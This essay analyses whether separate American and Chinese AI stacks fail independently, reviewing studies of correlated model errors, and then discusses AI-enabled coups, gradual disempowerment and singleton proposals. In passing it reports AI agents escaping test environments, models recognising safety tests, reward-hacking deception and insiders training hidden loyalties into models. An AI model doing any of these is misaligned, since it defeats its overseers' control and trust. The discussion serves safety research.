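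China has monocultures too. The co-founder of 360 Security Technology claimed that 90% of China's computers ran its antivirus software, according to The Straits Times' *Tech Outage Leaves China Unscathed Showcasing Drive for Selfsufficiency* (2024), though he may have been exaggerating. Chinese airlines and airports mainly use one passenger system, from state-owned China TravelSky, as Yicai Global's *Chinese Cybersecurity Stocks Soar After Global IT Outage* reports. That system did not depend on Windows and kept running in July 2024, but a bad update to it could ground flights across China while American airports worked normally.

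Faults in closed AI models can spread much as the CrowdStrike fault did, because when a developer changes a model it hosts, every customer may get the change at once. Downloaded copies of an open-weight model do not update themselves, so a bad new version cannot reach them, but an old flaw stays in every copy until its owner replaces it. Companies in both blocs use Chinese open models, so a flaw in one could cause failures in the United States and China at the same time, even if the two countries used separate chips.

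The outage is a poor guide to errors that nobody notices. A crashed computer shows a blue screen, but a model that recommends slightly wrong drug doses keeps running, so its users see no reason to switch. The outage was also an accident, whereas an attacker who wanted to stop both blocs could look for a flaw in each.

Releasing updates in stages is cheaper than maintaining a second stack, and it works within a single integrated market. CrowdStrike promised to do this for updates like the one it sent in July, starting with a small group of machines. If it had sent the July update to one machine in a hundred and waited, about 85,000 machines would have crashed. However, staged releases catch only faults that show up quickly.

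### Separate teams that made the same mistakes

Separate development does not guarantee independent failures. In the 1970s, software engineers proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program without consulting each other. The versions run together, and a majority vote decides the answer. The method should be very reliable if the teams make unrelated mistakes.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for part of a simple anti-missile system. Each student's program had to analyse radar points and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each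 other. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more and checked the answers against a heavily tested 28th program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if their failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed all of the same tests. The Irvine program failed fewer than one test in a thousand overall, so chance would have produced less than one shared failure.

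Several programmers had misunderstood the same mathematics. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results when a computer rounds its numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing whether the angle at one point was zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, rather than blaming the specification, which had already gone through an earlier experiment. They also suggested that ordinary testing may remove each programmer's individual slips but leave the shared misconceptions.

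All the shared faults in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so the distance between the teams did not prevent them. American and Chinese AI developers are further apart, but they read many of the same papers and train their models on much of the same web text. However, the programs in the experiment were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, and students wrote them to solve a single problem. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may improve reliability less than the theory predicts, which does not mean that it never helps.

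In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. The agents came from several companies, and some ran Alibaba's Qwen models. They produced 48 programs that passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, against about 115 expected. Ron and colleagues traced many of these shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Models from two different blocs could misread the same unclear instruction in the same way.

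Voting still cut failures from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. About 68% of possible groups of three never failed. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems, where voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct answers from 88% to 91%. That was less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. Groups of programs written by a single model achieved less than 30% of that possible gain, so using different models helped.

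### Shared data and shared blind spots

AI models can also fail together because they learned from the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies how likely it is that several models all get the same case wrong. Some errors come from chance in the training process, and training again on the same data can correct them. Other errors come from gaps in the data, and every model trained on that data will share them.

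If one in 1,000 cases is of a certain kind, a random sample of 1,000 cases has about a 37% chance of containing none. If it contains none, two models trained on that sample will both lack examples of that kind. If two developers each collect their own random sample of 1,000, the chance that both samples miss it is about 14%.

But if the developers pool their 2,000 cases, the chance that the event is missing from the data is also 14%, and otherwise both models will have trained on it. For rare events, such as an unusual fault in a power grid, sharing data is therefore better than keeping it separate. Blocs that keep their records of such events secret would make each other's models worse without making a joint failure any less likely.

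### Why users may choose too little variety

Without national barriers, users might all choose the same AI system even if variety would serve them better. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that this can happen when two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked available candidate.

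Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. The Mallows model is a standard model of imperfect rankings in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. If that factor is 2 for the humans and 2.2 for the algorithm, a human puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60%. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

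| | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.41 | 6.19 |

The algorithm is the better choice for each firm whatever its rival does. But when both use it, each gets 6.19, slightly less than the 6.21 they would get if both used humans. The firm that hires second has to take whoever the shared ranking put second, who is worth 5.00 on average. A new human ranking would give it 5.13, despite being less accurate, because it might correct the algorithm's mistakes.

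Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this trap exists for any level of human accuracy if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either ranking must be better, on average, than the second candidate in that ranking. Second, the firm hiring second must do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because a good candidate is then more likely to still be available.

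Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, and they also hold for three candidates if the errors in judging each one follow a bell curve. They can fail with other kinds of error or with more candidates. In another standard model, Plackett–Luce, sharing a ranking does no harm. If the algorithm is much better than the humans, both firms should use it.

The losses are usually small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the total value of the people hired falls by about 4%, and in the table above it falls by 0.2%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

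Their theorem concerns average decisions on normal days. It bears on catastrophic risk because each firm ignores the harm its choice does to others, and that harm could be far larger in a widespread outage. A hospital that picks the best available model has little reason to care that every other hospital has picked it too. Borders that push some users onto another system create variety that the market would not. A regulator could get the same result without borders, for example by limiting how many of a country's hospitals may depend on the same model.

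### When a second system is useful

A second system protects people only if they can switch to it or use it to check the first. Suppose an American and a Chinese model each fail 10% of the time, independently. Both fail at once 1% of the time, but a hospital that can use just one of them loses service 10% of the time. If the hospital could switch to the other model whenever it noticed a failure, it would lose service 1% of the time if it noticed every failure and 5.5% of the time if it noticed half of them.

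Before it can switch models, the hospital needs a contract, trained staff, software that works with either model, and permission from its government. Blocs that tune their models to their own chips and restrict foreign access make switching harder. Separation makes two systems less likely to fail together, but it can also stop people from using one when the other fails. Companies in countries that still mix American and Chinese layers may therefore be better protected than companies in either superpower.

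Checking one system against another also has limits, because a disagreement between two systems doesn't show which one is right. That takes at least a third system and a vote. Knight and Leveson describe how the Airbus A310 ran two separate programs to control its wing flaps. If their results differed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. Swedish State Railways turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. Trains can stop safely while engineers find out which program is wrong, but shutting down a power grid is often unsafe.

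Two blocs could have less variety than one integrated market. Suppose four independent models, each with a 10% chance of failure, compete worldwide. All four would fail together 0.01% of the time. If each bloc instead required everyone to use one national model, the two models would fail together 1% of the time, and nobody could switch when their own bloc's model failed. Even without such a rule, a flaw in one popular Chinese open model could spread to several companies' products, because the companies build on each other's weights.

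## Whether national AI models really fail in different ways

A second AI system is a good backup only if it keeps working when the first one fails. In the earlier calculation, the chance of a joint failure depended mostly on β, the share of failures with a common cause. Several research teams have measured how often language models make the same mistakes, though most compared models from different companies, not different countries.

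### How often two models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The questions covered subjects such as law, economics and astronomy. The data came from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions.

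When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Models picking wrong answers at random would have agreed about 13% and 33% of the time. If two models each get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, independently, both will be wrong on about 40. At a 60% agreement rate, they will give the same wrong answer to 24 of those, and comparing their answers would not reveal the error.

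On the first leaderboard, sharing a company raised the agreement rate by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture (the basic design of the network) raised it by 7.6. Accuracy mattered more on the second leaderboard. The regression by Kim and colleagues implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, pick the same wrong answer about 74% of the time, and that sharing a company adds only two percentage points.

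Models from different companies can also have a connection that isn't public. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends that people who combine models measure how independent the models are, and measure again after each update, because vendors train on overlapping text and often start from the same base models.

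*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar result with a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected by chance. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If the observed figure is 91%, the pair scores 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to each option. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even though the paper compared each model only with those from other developers.

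Whether models fail in different ways matters because developers increasingly use one model to grade or train another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that made the same mistakes as they did, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model from Alibaba marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B right 67% of the time, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions the small Qwen model had scored 41% and Llama 51%. A judge from a rival bloc may therefore be stricter than one from the same family, but the Qwen judge seems to have marked both models too highly.

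### Why researchers dispute the measurements

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that such results depend on what researchers count as independence and on which models and questions they include. Garg also co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues, so he is partly criticizing his own work.

The first choice matters because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each get half of all questions wrong. If every question were equally hard and the models' errors were independent, both would be wrong on 25% of questions. But if half the questions were easy, with a 10% chance of error, and half were hard, with a 90% chance, both would be wrong on 41%, even if their errors on each question were independent.

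Jo and colleagues reanalysed both leaderboards with item response theory, the method that CAISI used to compare models, and gave each question its own difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can make any pattern of agreement look like independence. Researchers cannot determine from the data which baseline is right, so they have to justify their choice.

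The choice of models matters just as much. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models looked independent, although they probably share designs and training data. The method treated any question that every model got wrong as hard, so the similarity showed up only after the researchers added other companies' models. A government that tested only its own bloc's models could likewise mistake a shared fault for a difficult problem.

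The right baseline depends on what someone wants to know. A hospital choosing a backup model cares how often both models fail, whatever the reason, so it needs the 41% figure from the example above. Someone deciding whether to separate AI stacks needs to know how many of those joint failures separation could prevent. Separation could not prevent failures on problems that are hard for any model. But some questions may look hard only because every current model learned from the same web pages, and separation might eventually change that.

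Read this way, the early studies are good evidence that models often fail together, but weak evidence about why. Kim and colleagues avoid part of the problem by looking only at questions that both models got wrong, but independent models can still agree often when one wrong answer is more tempting than the others. If one wrong option attracts 70% of errors and two others attract 15% each, independent models will choose the same wrong answer on 54% of the questions they both miss, close to the 60% in the study.

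The same difficulty arises in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini to forecast 568 events and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three behave like a single forecaster with some noise. But forecasters' errors can be highly correlated even when their misjudgements are independent, because a surprising event makes them all wrong in the same direction. For example, two forecasters who started at 50% on every question and added their own independent misjudgements, typically of 20 points, would have errors correlated at 0.86. Better evidence of a shared fault is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average.

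Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, use a stricter baseline. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and, for each pair, used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question would coincide. This accounts for tempting wrong answers, but not fully for hard questions.

To predict which models fail together, they also collected each model's answers to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed pairs of answers into one file. If two answers share patterns, the joint file is hardly larger than the file for one answer alone. They corrected for letter frequencies by repeating this with scrambled text. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, excess shared failure averaged 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 among those with the least. Choosing models with very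 different writing roughly halved the excess but did not remove it. Similarity of meaning, which users notice more easily, predicted almost nothing.

### Comparing American and Chinese models

Neither Kim and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues sorted their results by country, but Kim and colleagues' model list allows a rough estimate. Twelve of the 71 models on their second leaderboard were Chinese (from Alibaba, DeepSeek and 01.AI), so 708 of the 2,485 pairs matched a Chinese model with a foreign one. About 62 of the 2,485 pairs agreed no more often than random choice would predict. Even if all 62 were Chinese–foreign pairs, 91% of such pairs would still have agreed more often than that, as every pair on the first leaderboard did.

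These figures show that models from different countries are not independent. They may still be somewhat less alike than models from the same country, but the study does not report an average for Chinese–foreign pairs that would test this. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and random choice is a weak baseline.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks. Most of the models did badly, and their scores rose and fell together from task to task, with an average correlation of 0.90. Claude and Gemini did better, and their scores were almost uncorrelated, at 0.12. DeepSeek scored as poorly as the weaker group. Claude and Gemini are both American, so the clearest difference in this data was between companies in the same country.

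In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires about moral values, 20 times each in English and in Chinese. They compared the results with the answers of thousands of people in both countries. On both questionnaires, the models from both countries answered more like Americans than like Chinese people.

On one questionnaire, the Chinese models leaned slightly less towards American answers, by about a tenth of the overall lean. On the other, a model's origin made no detectable difference. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was a Chinese citizen, helped only a little. Three American and two Chinese models refused to answer some questions every time, so refusals did not divide neatly by country either. These results are more surprising because Beijing requires Chinese models to express socialist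 values. But models with similar opinions about divorce or the death penalty could still fail in different ways.

### Where the similarities come from

Shared web text is probably the most widespread cause of similar failures, and the slowest to change. In *Cultural Authenticity*, MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude to describe the cultures of nine countries, then compared the descriptions with what residents thought important. The three models made nearly identical errors, with correlations above 0.97. Shared training text is a likely reason, but the study did not test this and included no Chinese models.

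If the American and Chinese governments cut their networks off from each other tomorrow, developers on both sides would still have the old web pages, books and scientific papers. Suppose, for illustration, that each side then grew its training text by 10% a year from sources the other could not see. After five years, about 62% of each side's text would still be material both had before the split. Developers could diverge faster by giving more weight to new material or by generating their own training text.

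Nearly all large models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Architectures and training methods could diverge within one or two generations of models if companies stopped publishing their research or designed models around different chips. But Goel and colleagues found early signs that even Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, may not make errors much more varied. They also found that stronger models tend to make similar mistakes, especially when they have had extra training in following instructions, so this training does not seem to add variety.

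Distillation could make a Chinese model resemble an American one more directly. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The accusation is unproven, but The Decoder suggests that distillation would explain why K3 did well on general tests and poorly on hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would be missing from the training data. Alternatively, Moonshot may have put less work into hacking. If The Decoder is right, distillation makes models alike in everyday work but not in the areas that the original developer blocks.

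Cutting off access to American models would reduce distillation fairly quickly, because each new generation of models needs fresh outputs. But companies can collect outputs through accounts in other countries, and people post a lot of AI-written text on the public web. Earlier outputs would also stay in the training data, so the next generation could still carry some of the American models' habits.

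Models are most similar when they start from the same weights. A developer who adapts an open model starts with all of its parameters, and further training usually changes only part of its behaviour. In the data that Kim and colleagues used, two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. The first leaderboard also includes Korean and Japanese adaptations of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. In 2025 AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, released some Sea-Lion models built on Gemma and others built on Alibaba's Qwen. Models like these give a country better results in its own languages, but they add little protection against a fault in the original.

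Sharing an architecture is a much weaker link than sharing weights, and the leaderboard data mixes the two. DeepSeek trained its 67-billion-parameter model from scratch, but the leaderboard lists it under the Llama architecture. The 7.6-point effect of a shared architecture therefore combines models that share only a design with models that also share weights.

Separation would have little direct effect on how much the United States and China share model weights, because the leading developers in both countries train their own base models. Within months, though, it could change which base models other countries use. A government that lost access to new versions of Qwen could build its next model on Gemma, and one that lost access to Gemma could switch to Qwen. If most countries chose a base model according to their alliances, the world could have dozens of national models that share two main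 sets of underlying faults.

### Whether the differences matter for dangerous failures

American and Chinese models differ in some ways. On politically sensitive subjects, Kimi K2 Thinking repeated Communist Party positions far more often in Chinese than in English. American models also did worse than Chinese ones on questions about traditional Chinese culture, according to *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* (2026). These differences could matter in an emergency. A model that knows Chinese regulations and place names might handle a flood in Hunan better than an American one, and a censored model might withhold facts about an accident that embarrassed officials.

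Safeguards differ too, but adding a weak safeguard to a strong one gives little extra protection. Suppose a company answered a request only if both an American model and DeepSeek's most secure model would answer it. At the rates in CAISI's 2025 jailbreak test, 7.5% of malicious requests would get through even if the two models' failures were independent, compared with 8% for the American model alone. A second safeguard helps much only if it is reasonably good and fails on different requests.

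Separate hardware protects against faults in chips and the software that runs them. In August 2025, a configuration error on Google's TPU chips made some Claude models insert stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Customers who used Claude through other companies' cloud platforms did not have this problem. But if a fault is in a model's weights, it will remain on any chip. DeepSeek V4, for example, can run on both Huawei and Nvidia chips, but switching between them would not remove any tendency to mislead its users.

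The exam questions, forecasts and surveys in these studies provide little evidence about deception, sabotage or escape from human control, the failures that matter most for catastrophic risk. None of the studies measured how often an American and a Chinese model fail in the same dangerous situation.

There are some reasons to expect models from both countries to share such failures. Developers in both countries train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, which can teach a model to exploit flaws in the test instead of doing the work. If deception arises this way, models from both countries could develop it without copying each other. OpenAI's agents and Moonshot's Kimi K3 have both broken out of test environments. But companies choose different rewards and safety training, and these choices might affect dangerous behaviour more than they affect answers to exam questions.

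Existing results cannot settle whether national AI models fail in different ways, because they give rates for individual models and not the overlap between them. For example, if Kimi K2.6 and Claude 4.5 Opus faced the same safety tests and recognised them as tests at the rates Neo Research found, the share that both recognised could be anywhere from about 40% to 60%. Testers would need each model's results for each scenario to calculate the actual overlap.

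### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could take two models from each of five American and five Chinese companies and record which scenarios each one fails. The 20 models would form 190 pairs, in which the two models come from the same company, from different companies in the same country, or from different countries.

| Pair | Number | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|
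| Same company | 10 | How alike closely related models are |
| Different companies, same country | 80 | The variety that competition within one country provides |
| Different countries | 100 | Any further variety between the two countries |

The models compared should be about equally capable, because more accurate models make more similar errors. Otherwise, researchers might mistake a gap in ability for a difference between countries. They could match ability by comparing Chinese models with American ones released some months earlier.

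The scenarios should test dangerous failures, such as missing a backdoor in code, mismanaging a simulated power grid, obeying hostile instructions hidden in an email, or failing to admit that a job is unfinished. Researchers would run each scenario several times in English and in Chinese. They should also check any written reasoning for signs that the model recognised the test, since two models that behave well only because they recognise tests would both look safe.

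The main result would be how often both models in a pair fail the same scenario, which researchers could use to estimate β. They could find out how much of the overlap comes from hard scenarios by estimating each scenario's difficulty from models outside the pair. Jo and colleagues recommend choosing several reasonable baselines and checking whether the conclusion holds under all of them. The 190 pairs would not be independent, because each model appears in 19 of them. Tieman and Markou deal with the same problem by resampling whole models when they calculate uncertainty.

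If pairs of models from different countries shared fewer failures than pairs from different companies in one country, the difference would show how much variety national borders add beyond ordinary competition. If both kinds of pairs shared failures equally often, borders would add none. Repeating the test each year would show whether the difference grew as the countries' AI stacks separated.

This experiment would not show what caused any difference, because American and Chinese models differ in many ways at once. To find the cause, researchers could train small models from scratch and independently vary the source of the training text, the architecture, the chips, and whether the model learned from another model's outputs. Testing every combination of two versions of each would take 16 models. Small models may not be capable enough to deceive anyone, so the results would probably explain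 ordinary errors better than dangerous ones.

Britain's AI Security Institute or Neo Research in Singapore could run the experiment, since both have already tested American and Chinese models. They would need permission from American companies to test closed models without safeguards, and from Chinese companies too if those companies stopped publishing weights.

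## Whether separate AI powers check one another

Separate AI stacks might also help protect people from a small group using AI to seize power and keep it, which could happen even if every model works as intended. If one project had far better AI than everyone else, its leaders might be able to do this worldwide. Rival blocs with AI of similar strength could resist. But a rival abroad may do little for people whose own government turns against them.

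### How a small group could take power

Rulers need other people to cooperate. In August 1991 senior Soviet officials tried to seize power, but their troops never stormed the Moscow parliament where the opposition had gathered, and the attempt collapsed within three days. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this need for cooperation.

In one account, the danger starts when AI can replace the people rulers depend on. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a civil servant can leak a plan or work slowly. A leader who could police a country with drones and run its ministries with software would need far fewer soldiers and civil servants, so their refusal would matter much less.

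The AI systems that replace these people have to take orders from someone. A president could demand that military AI obey the president personally, even when an order is illegal. Other people might notice the demand and object. An insider at an AI company could instead train a hidden loyalty into a model, which would behave normally until the insider needed it. Once AI systems do most of the building of their successors, each generation could pass the loyalty to the next. Davidson and colleagues think a few such systems might be enough for a coup, because past coups have succeeded with a handful of battalions while the rest of the army stood aside.

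The group would also need to keep the most useful abilities, such as hacking, weapons design and strategic planning, away from anyone who might oppose it. Only a few organisations build frontier models, and a project whose AI took over its research could pull ahead of the others. Inside the project, a chief executive or an official could limit the best systems to a few people on security grounds. Such limits can be reasonable, as when Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, but they leave fewer people able to match whoever controls the model.

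This is all a projection, since the AI of 2026 cannot run an army or a ministry without people. Davidson and colleagues also propose safeguards that do not depend on a foreign rival. Developers could train AI to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several independent bodies.

### What a rival bloc could do about it

A rival with comparable AI could protect its own networks and armed forces, so a group that took over one bloc would not automatically control the other. Suppose a single project supplied the whole world with its best AI, and its leaders had a 5% chance (an invented figure) of seizing power over some period. With two independent projects at 5% each, the chance of a seizure in at least one bloc is 9.75%, but the chance of a seizure in both is only 0.25%. Two blocs make a dictatorship somewhere more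 likely and a worldwide dictatorship much less likely, which is a good trade if a worldwide dictatorship would be permanent and a local one would not.

The chances of a coup in each of the two blocs are probably not independent. A coup in one would frighten the other, whose leaders could then ask for emergency powers of their own.

Rivals also have the skill and the motive to expose each other's abuses. At present, Chinese abuses are easier to expose, because outsiders can look for hidden loyalties in Chinese models with public weights but not in closed American ones. Accusations from a rival are also easy to dismiss: if Beijing announced that an American military model secretly obeyed one man, many Americans would assume that Beijing was lying.

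People who dislike their own system can sometimes switch to a rival one. More than 2.5 million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and 1961, and the government lost so many workers that it built the Berlin Wall to stop them. Similarly, someone whose national AI hid the news could download a foreign model. But the Wall worked for 28 years, and a government that relied on AI for labor would have less reason to care whether its people left.

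The Cold War also gives little reason to expect outside rescue. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped each other from dominating the world, but each also propped up friendly dictators, and neither could free the other's citizens without risking nuclear war.

### One project or several

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes a way to create a balance of power without separate national stacks. He wants several democracies to fund a network of non-profit laboratories that would build AI to defend humanity against dangerous AI. The laboratories would be independent of governments and barred from using their work for military or economic dominance. They would share their progress with each other but keep much of it from everyone else, so that attackers could not design around the defences.

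Bengio worries that a democracy with the most advanced AI might stop being democratic. If that happened to one country in the network, or if its laboratory lost control of a system, the others would still have "comparable AI power". That equality depends on sharing, without which one laboratory could get far ahead. But laboratories that share methods may also share mistakes, and a thief who broke into the least secure one could steal the work of all. The proposal also excludes China, so the network would still face a rival bloc.

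*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, concludes that merging the West's leading AI developers into one would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but stresses how uncertain this is.

A merger would remove competitors that could expose wrongdoing and give customers a choice. It would also tie the merged project more closely to the US government. Officials could write rules to limit the project's power or make it sell access widely. But companies with competitors sell their best models because they would otherwise lose customers. A monopoly would lack that incentive and could stop selling access once it was powerful enough to ignore the rules.

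Merging Western AI developers into one project would end the race between them, and a single site might be easier to protect from theft. But Forethought expects China to speed up in response and to try harder to steal the project's models. It also thinks regulation could control much of the racing between Western companies, and that companies sometimes compete to look safer than one another.

Whether a merger would be worthwhile depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts the chance of a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, which it says is lower than many others' estimates. If a merger cut a 10% risk by a fifth, it would lower that risk by two percentage points, and a three-point rise in the risk of a coup would outweigh the reduction. For someone who puts the initial risk at 40%, the same cut would lower it by eight points, and the merger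 would look worthwhile.

Forethought thinks that how well AI projects are run matters more than how many there are. Domestic competitors, courts and a free press probably protect people inside a bloc better than a foreign rival does, because they can act where the abuse happens.

### How rivalry concentrates power at home

Fragmentation may weaken those domestic protections. A government that thinks it is in a race has a reason to merge its AI companies, classify their work and treat critics as a security problem. The rival government can then cite this to justify doing the same.

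During the Second World War, fear of a German atomic bomb led the United States to spend about $2 billion on a project that very few elected officials understood. Harry Truman, who had been vice-president for almost three months, learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. The secrecy had good military reasons, and the United States remained a democracy. But unlike a bomb, an AI system developed in secret might eventually be able to run the country for the people who controlled it, and those who could object would not know that the project existed.

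If rivalry raised the chance of a coup in each bloc from 5% to 10%, the chance of at least one coup would be 19%, nearly four times the chance under a single world project. The chance of coups in both blocs would be only 1%. Someone who cares mostly about avoiding a permanent worldwide dictatorship would still prefer two blocs, but someone equally worried about a dictatorship over half the world might not.

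A single national project would also remove some of the variety that protects a bloc's citizens from their own leaders. China still has at least seven developers, several of which publish their weights, so no single company or ministry has exclusive access to the country's best AI. If China merged these companies to catch up with the United States, or stopped them from publishing their weights, its citizens would lose that protection.

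### Outcomes that nobody chooses

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function. Workers receive about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even dictators have to keep enough people content.

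If AI did most of this work, companies and governments would have less need to please anyone. Governments could live off taxes on AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live off oil revenue, which tend to answer less to their citizens because they do not depend on citizens' taxes. Norway grew rich on oil but stayed democratic, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong, which suggests that countries have some choice about whether this happens.

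Several competing powers may be worse than one at keeping people in control, because a country that keeps people in charge of its army and economy may fall behind one that hands more decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries limit AI's role, the countries whose people have the least influence could end up with the strongest economies. Two blocs can prevent each other from conquering the world while citizens in both lose their influence.

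The strength of this pressure depends on what a country wants to protect. If AI let one country's economy grow by 30% a year (an invented rate), a rival that spent more on its citizens and grew at 27% would have an economy about 21% smaller after ten years. A rival that required human approval for every important decision, and grew at only 15% because of the delays, would have an economy less than a third of the size. A country could therefore support its people and fall only somewhat behind, but keeping them in charge could leave it far behind. Competition would then tend to produce citizens who are comfortable but have no influence, an outcome Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

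The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a similar process among companies in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In his story, software learns to do managers' jobs, and companies that do not use it fall behind. The automated companies begin trading mostly with each other, too fast for people to follow. In one version, some countries loosen their rules to attract these companies. Those countries' economies boom, and stricter countries have to loosen their own rules or decline. Eventually the companies use up the farmland, water and air that people need.

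Critch compares competing AI companies to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If you distract one of them, the rest keep going and the straggler soon catches up. Similarly, fixing or closing one company would change little, because another would take its place. He thinks people would need to reduce the competitive pressure as well as make each AI system safer.

The story doesn't clearly explain why each company's AI, if it really served its owners, would keep producing things while they ran out of water. Perhaps owners keep giving up control to stay competitive. A board might drop its monthly review of the AI because rival boards have dropped theirs, even though every board would prefer to keep the reviews. But the boards could also agree to keep them, and AI might make such agreements easier to reach and enforce.

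*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. A financial crash, a war or a popular revolt could interrupt it. Kulveit and colleagues reply in part that the economy, culture and government can weaken each other. For instance, if a government supported everyone who had lost their job to AI, people would become more dependent on a government that needed them less. The danger and the remedies are hard to test now, because no country has come close to running without its people's labour.

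### The case for a single decision-maker

If the danger comes from competition, one solution is a single authority that can stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a singleton, a world order with one decision-making body at the highest level. In *What Is a Singleton?* (2006), he explains that it could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a machine. It would need the power to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the major features of the world. It could end arms races and wars, and enforce a limit on AI that rival states would break.

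Bostrom made a related argument two years earlier in *The Future of Human Evolution*. He worried that unrestrained competition among advanced beings could gradually remove everything people value, since leisure and play may not help anyone win. He argued that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this. Kulveit and Critch describe a similar process over years or decades, so his argument applies to their scenarios too.

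Bostrom accepts that if a singleton (a single authority over the whole world) goes bad, all of civilisation does too. Bengio argues that a dictator is prone to mistakes because, like an AI model, a dictator may consider only one interpretation of the evidence, while democratic debate weighs several. A single authority would therefore need reliable ways for people to correct or replace it, but nobody has shown how to guarantee these once it controls the strongest AI.

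Governments could create such an authority by agreement, or the winner of a race to build AGI could become one without any agreement. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that AI could improve so quickly that the first project to build AGI would in effect become a world government. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers how governments could build AGI together, though it presents most of its work as unfinished. A joint project could adopt rules and a constitution before it had power, whereas the winner of a race would write its own afterwards.

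### How close the follower has to stay

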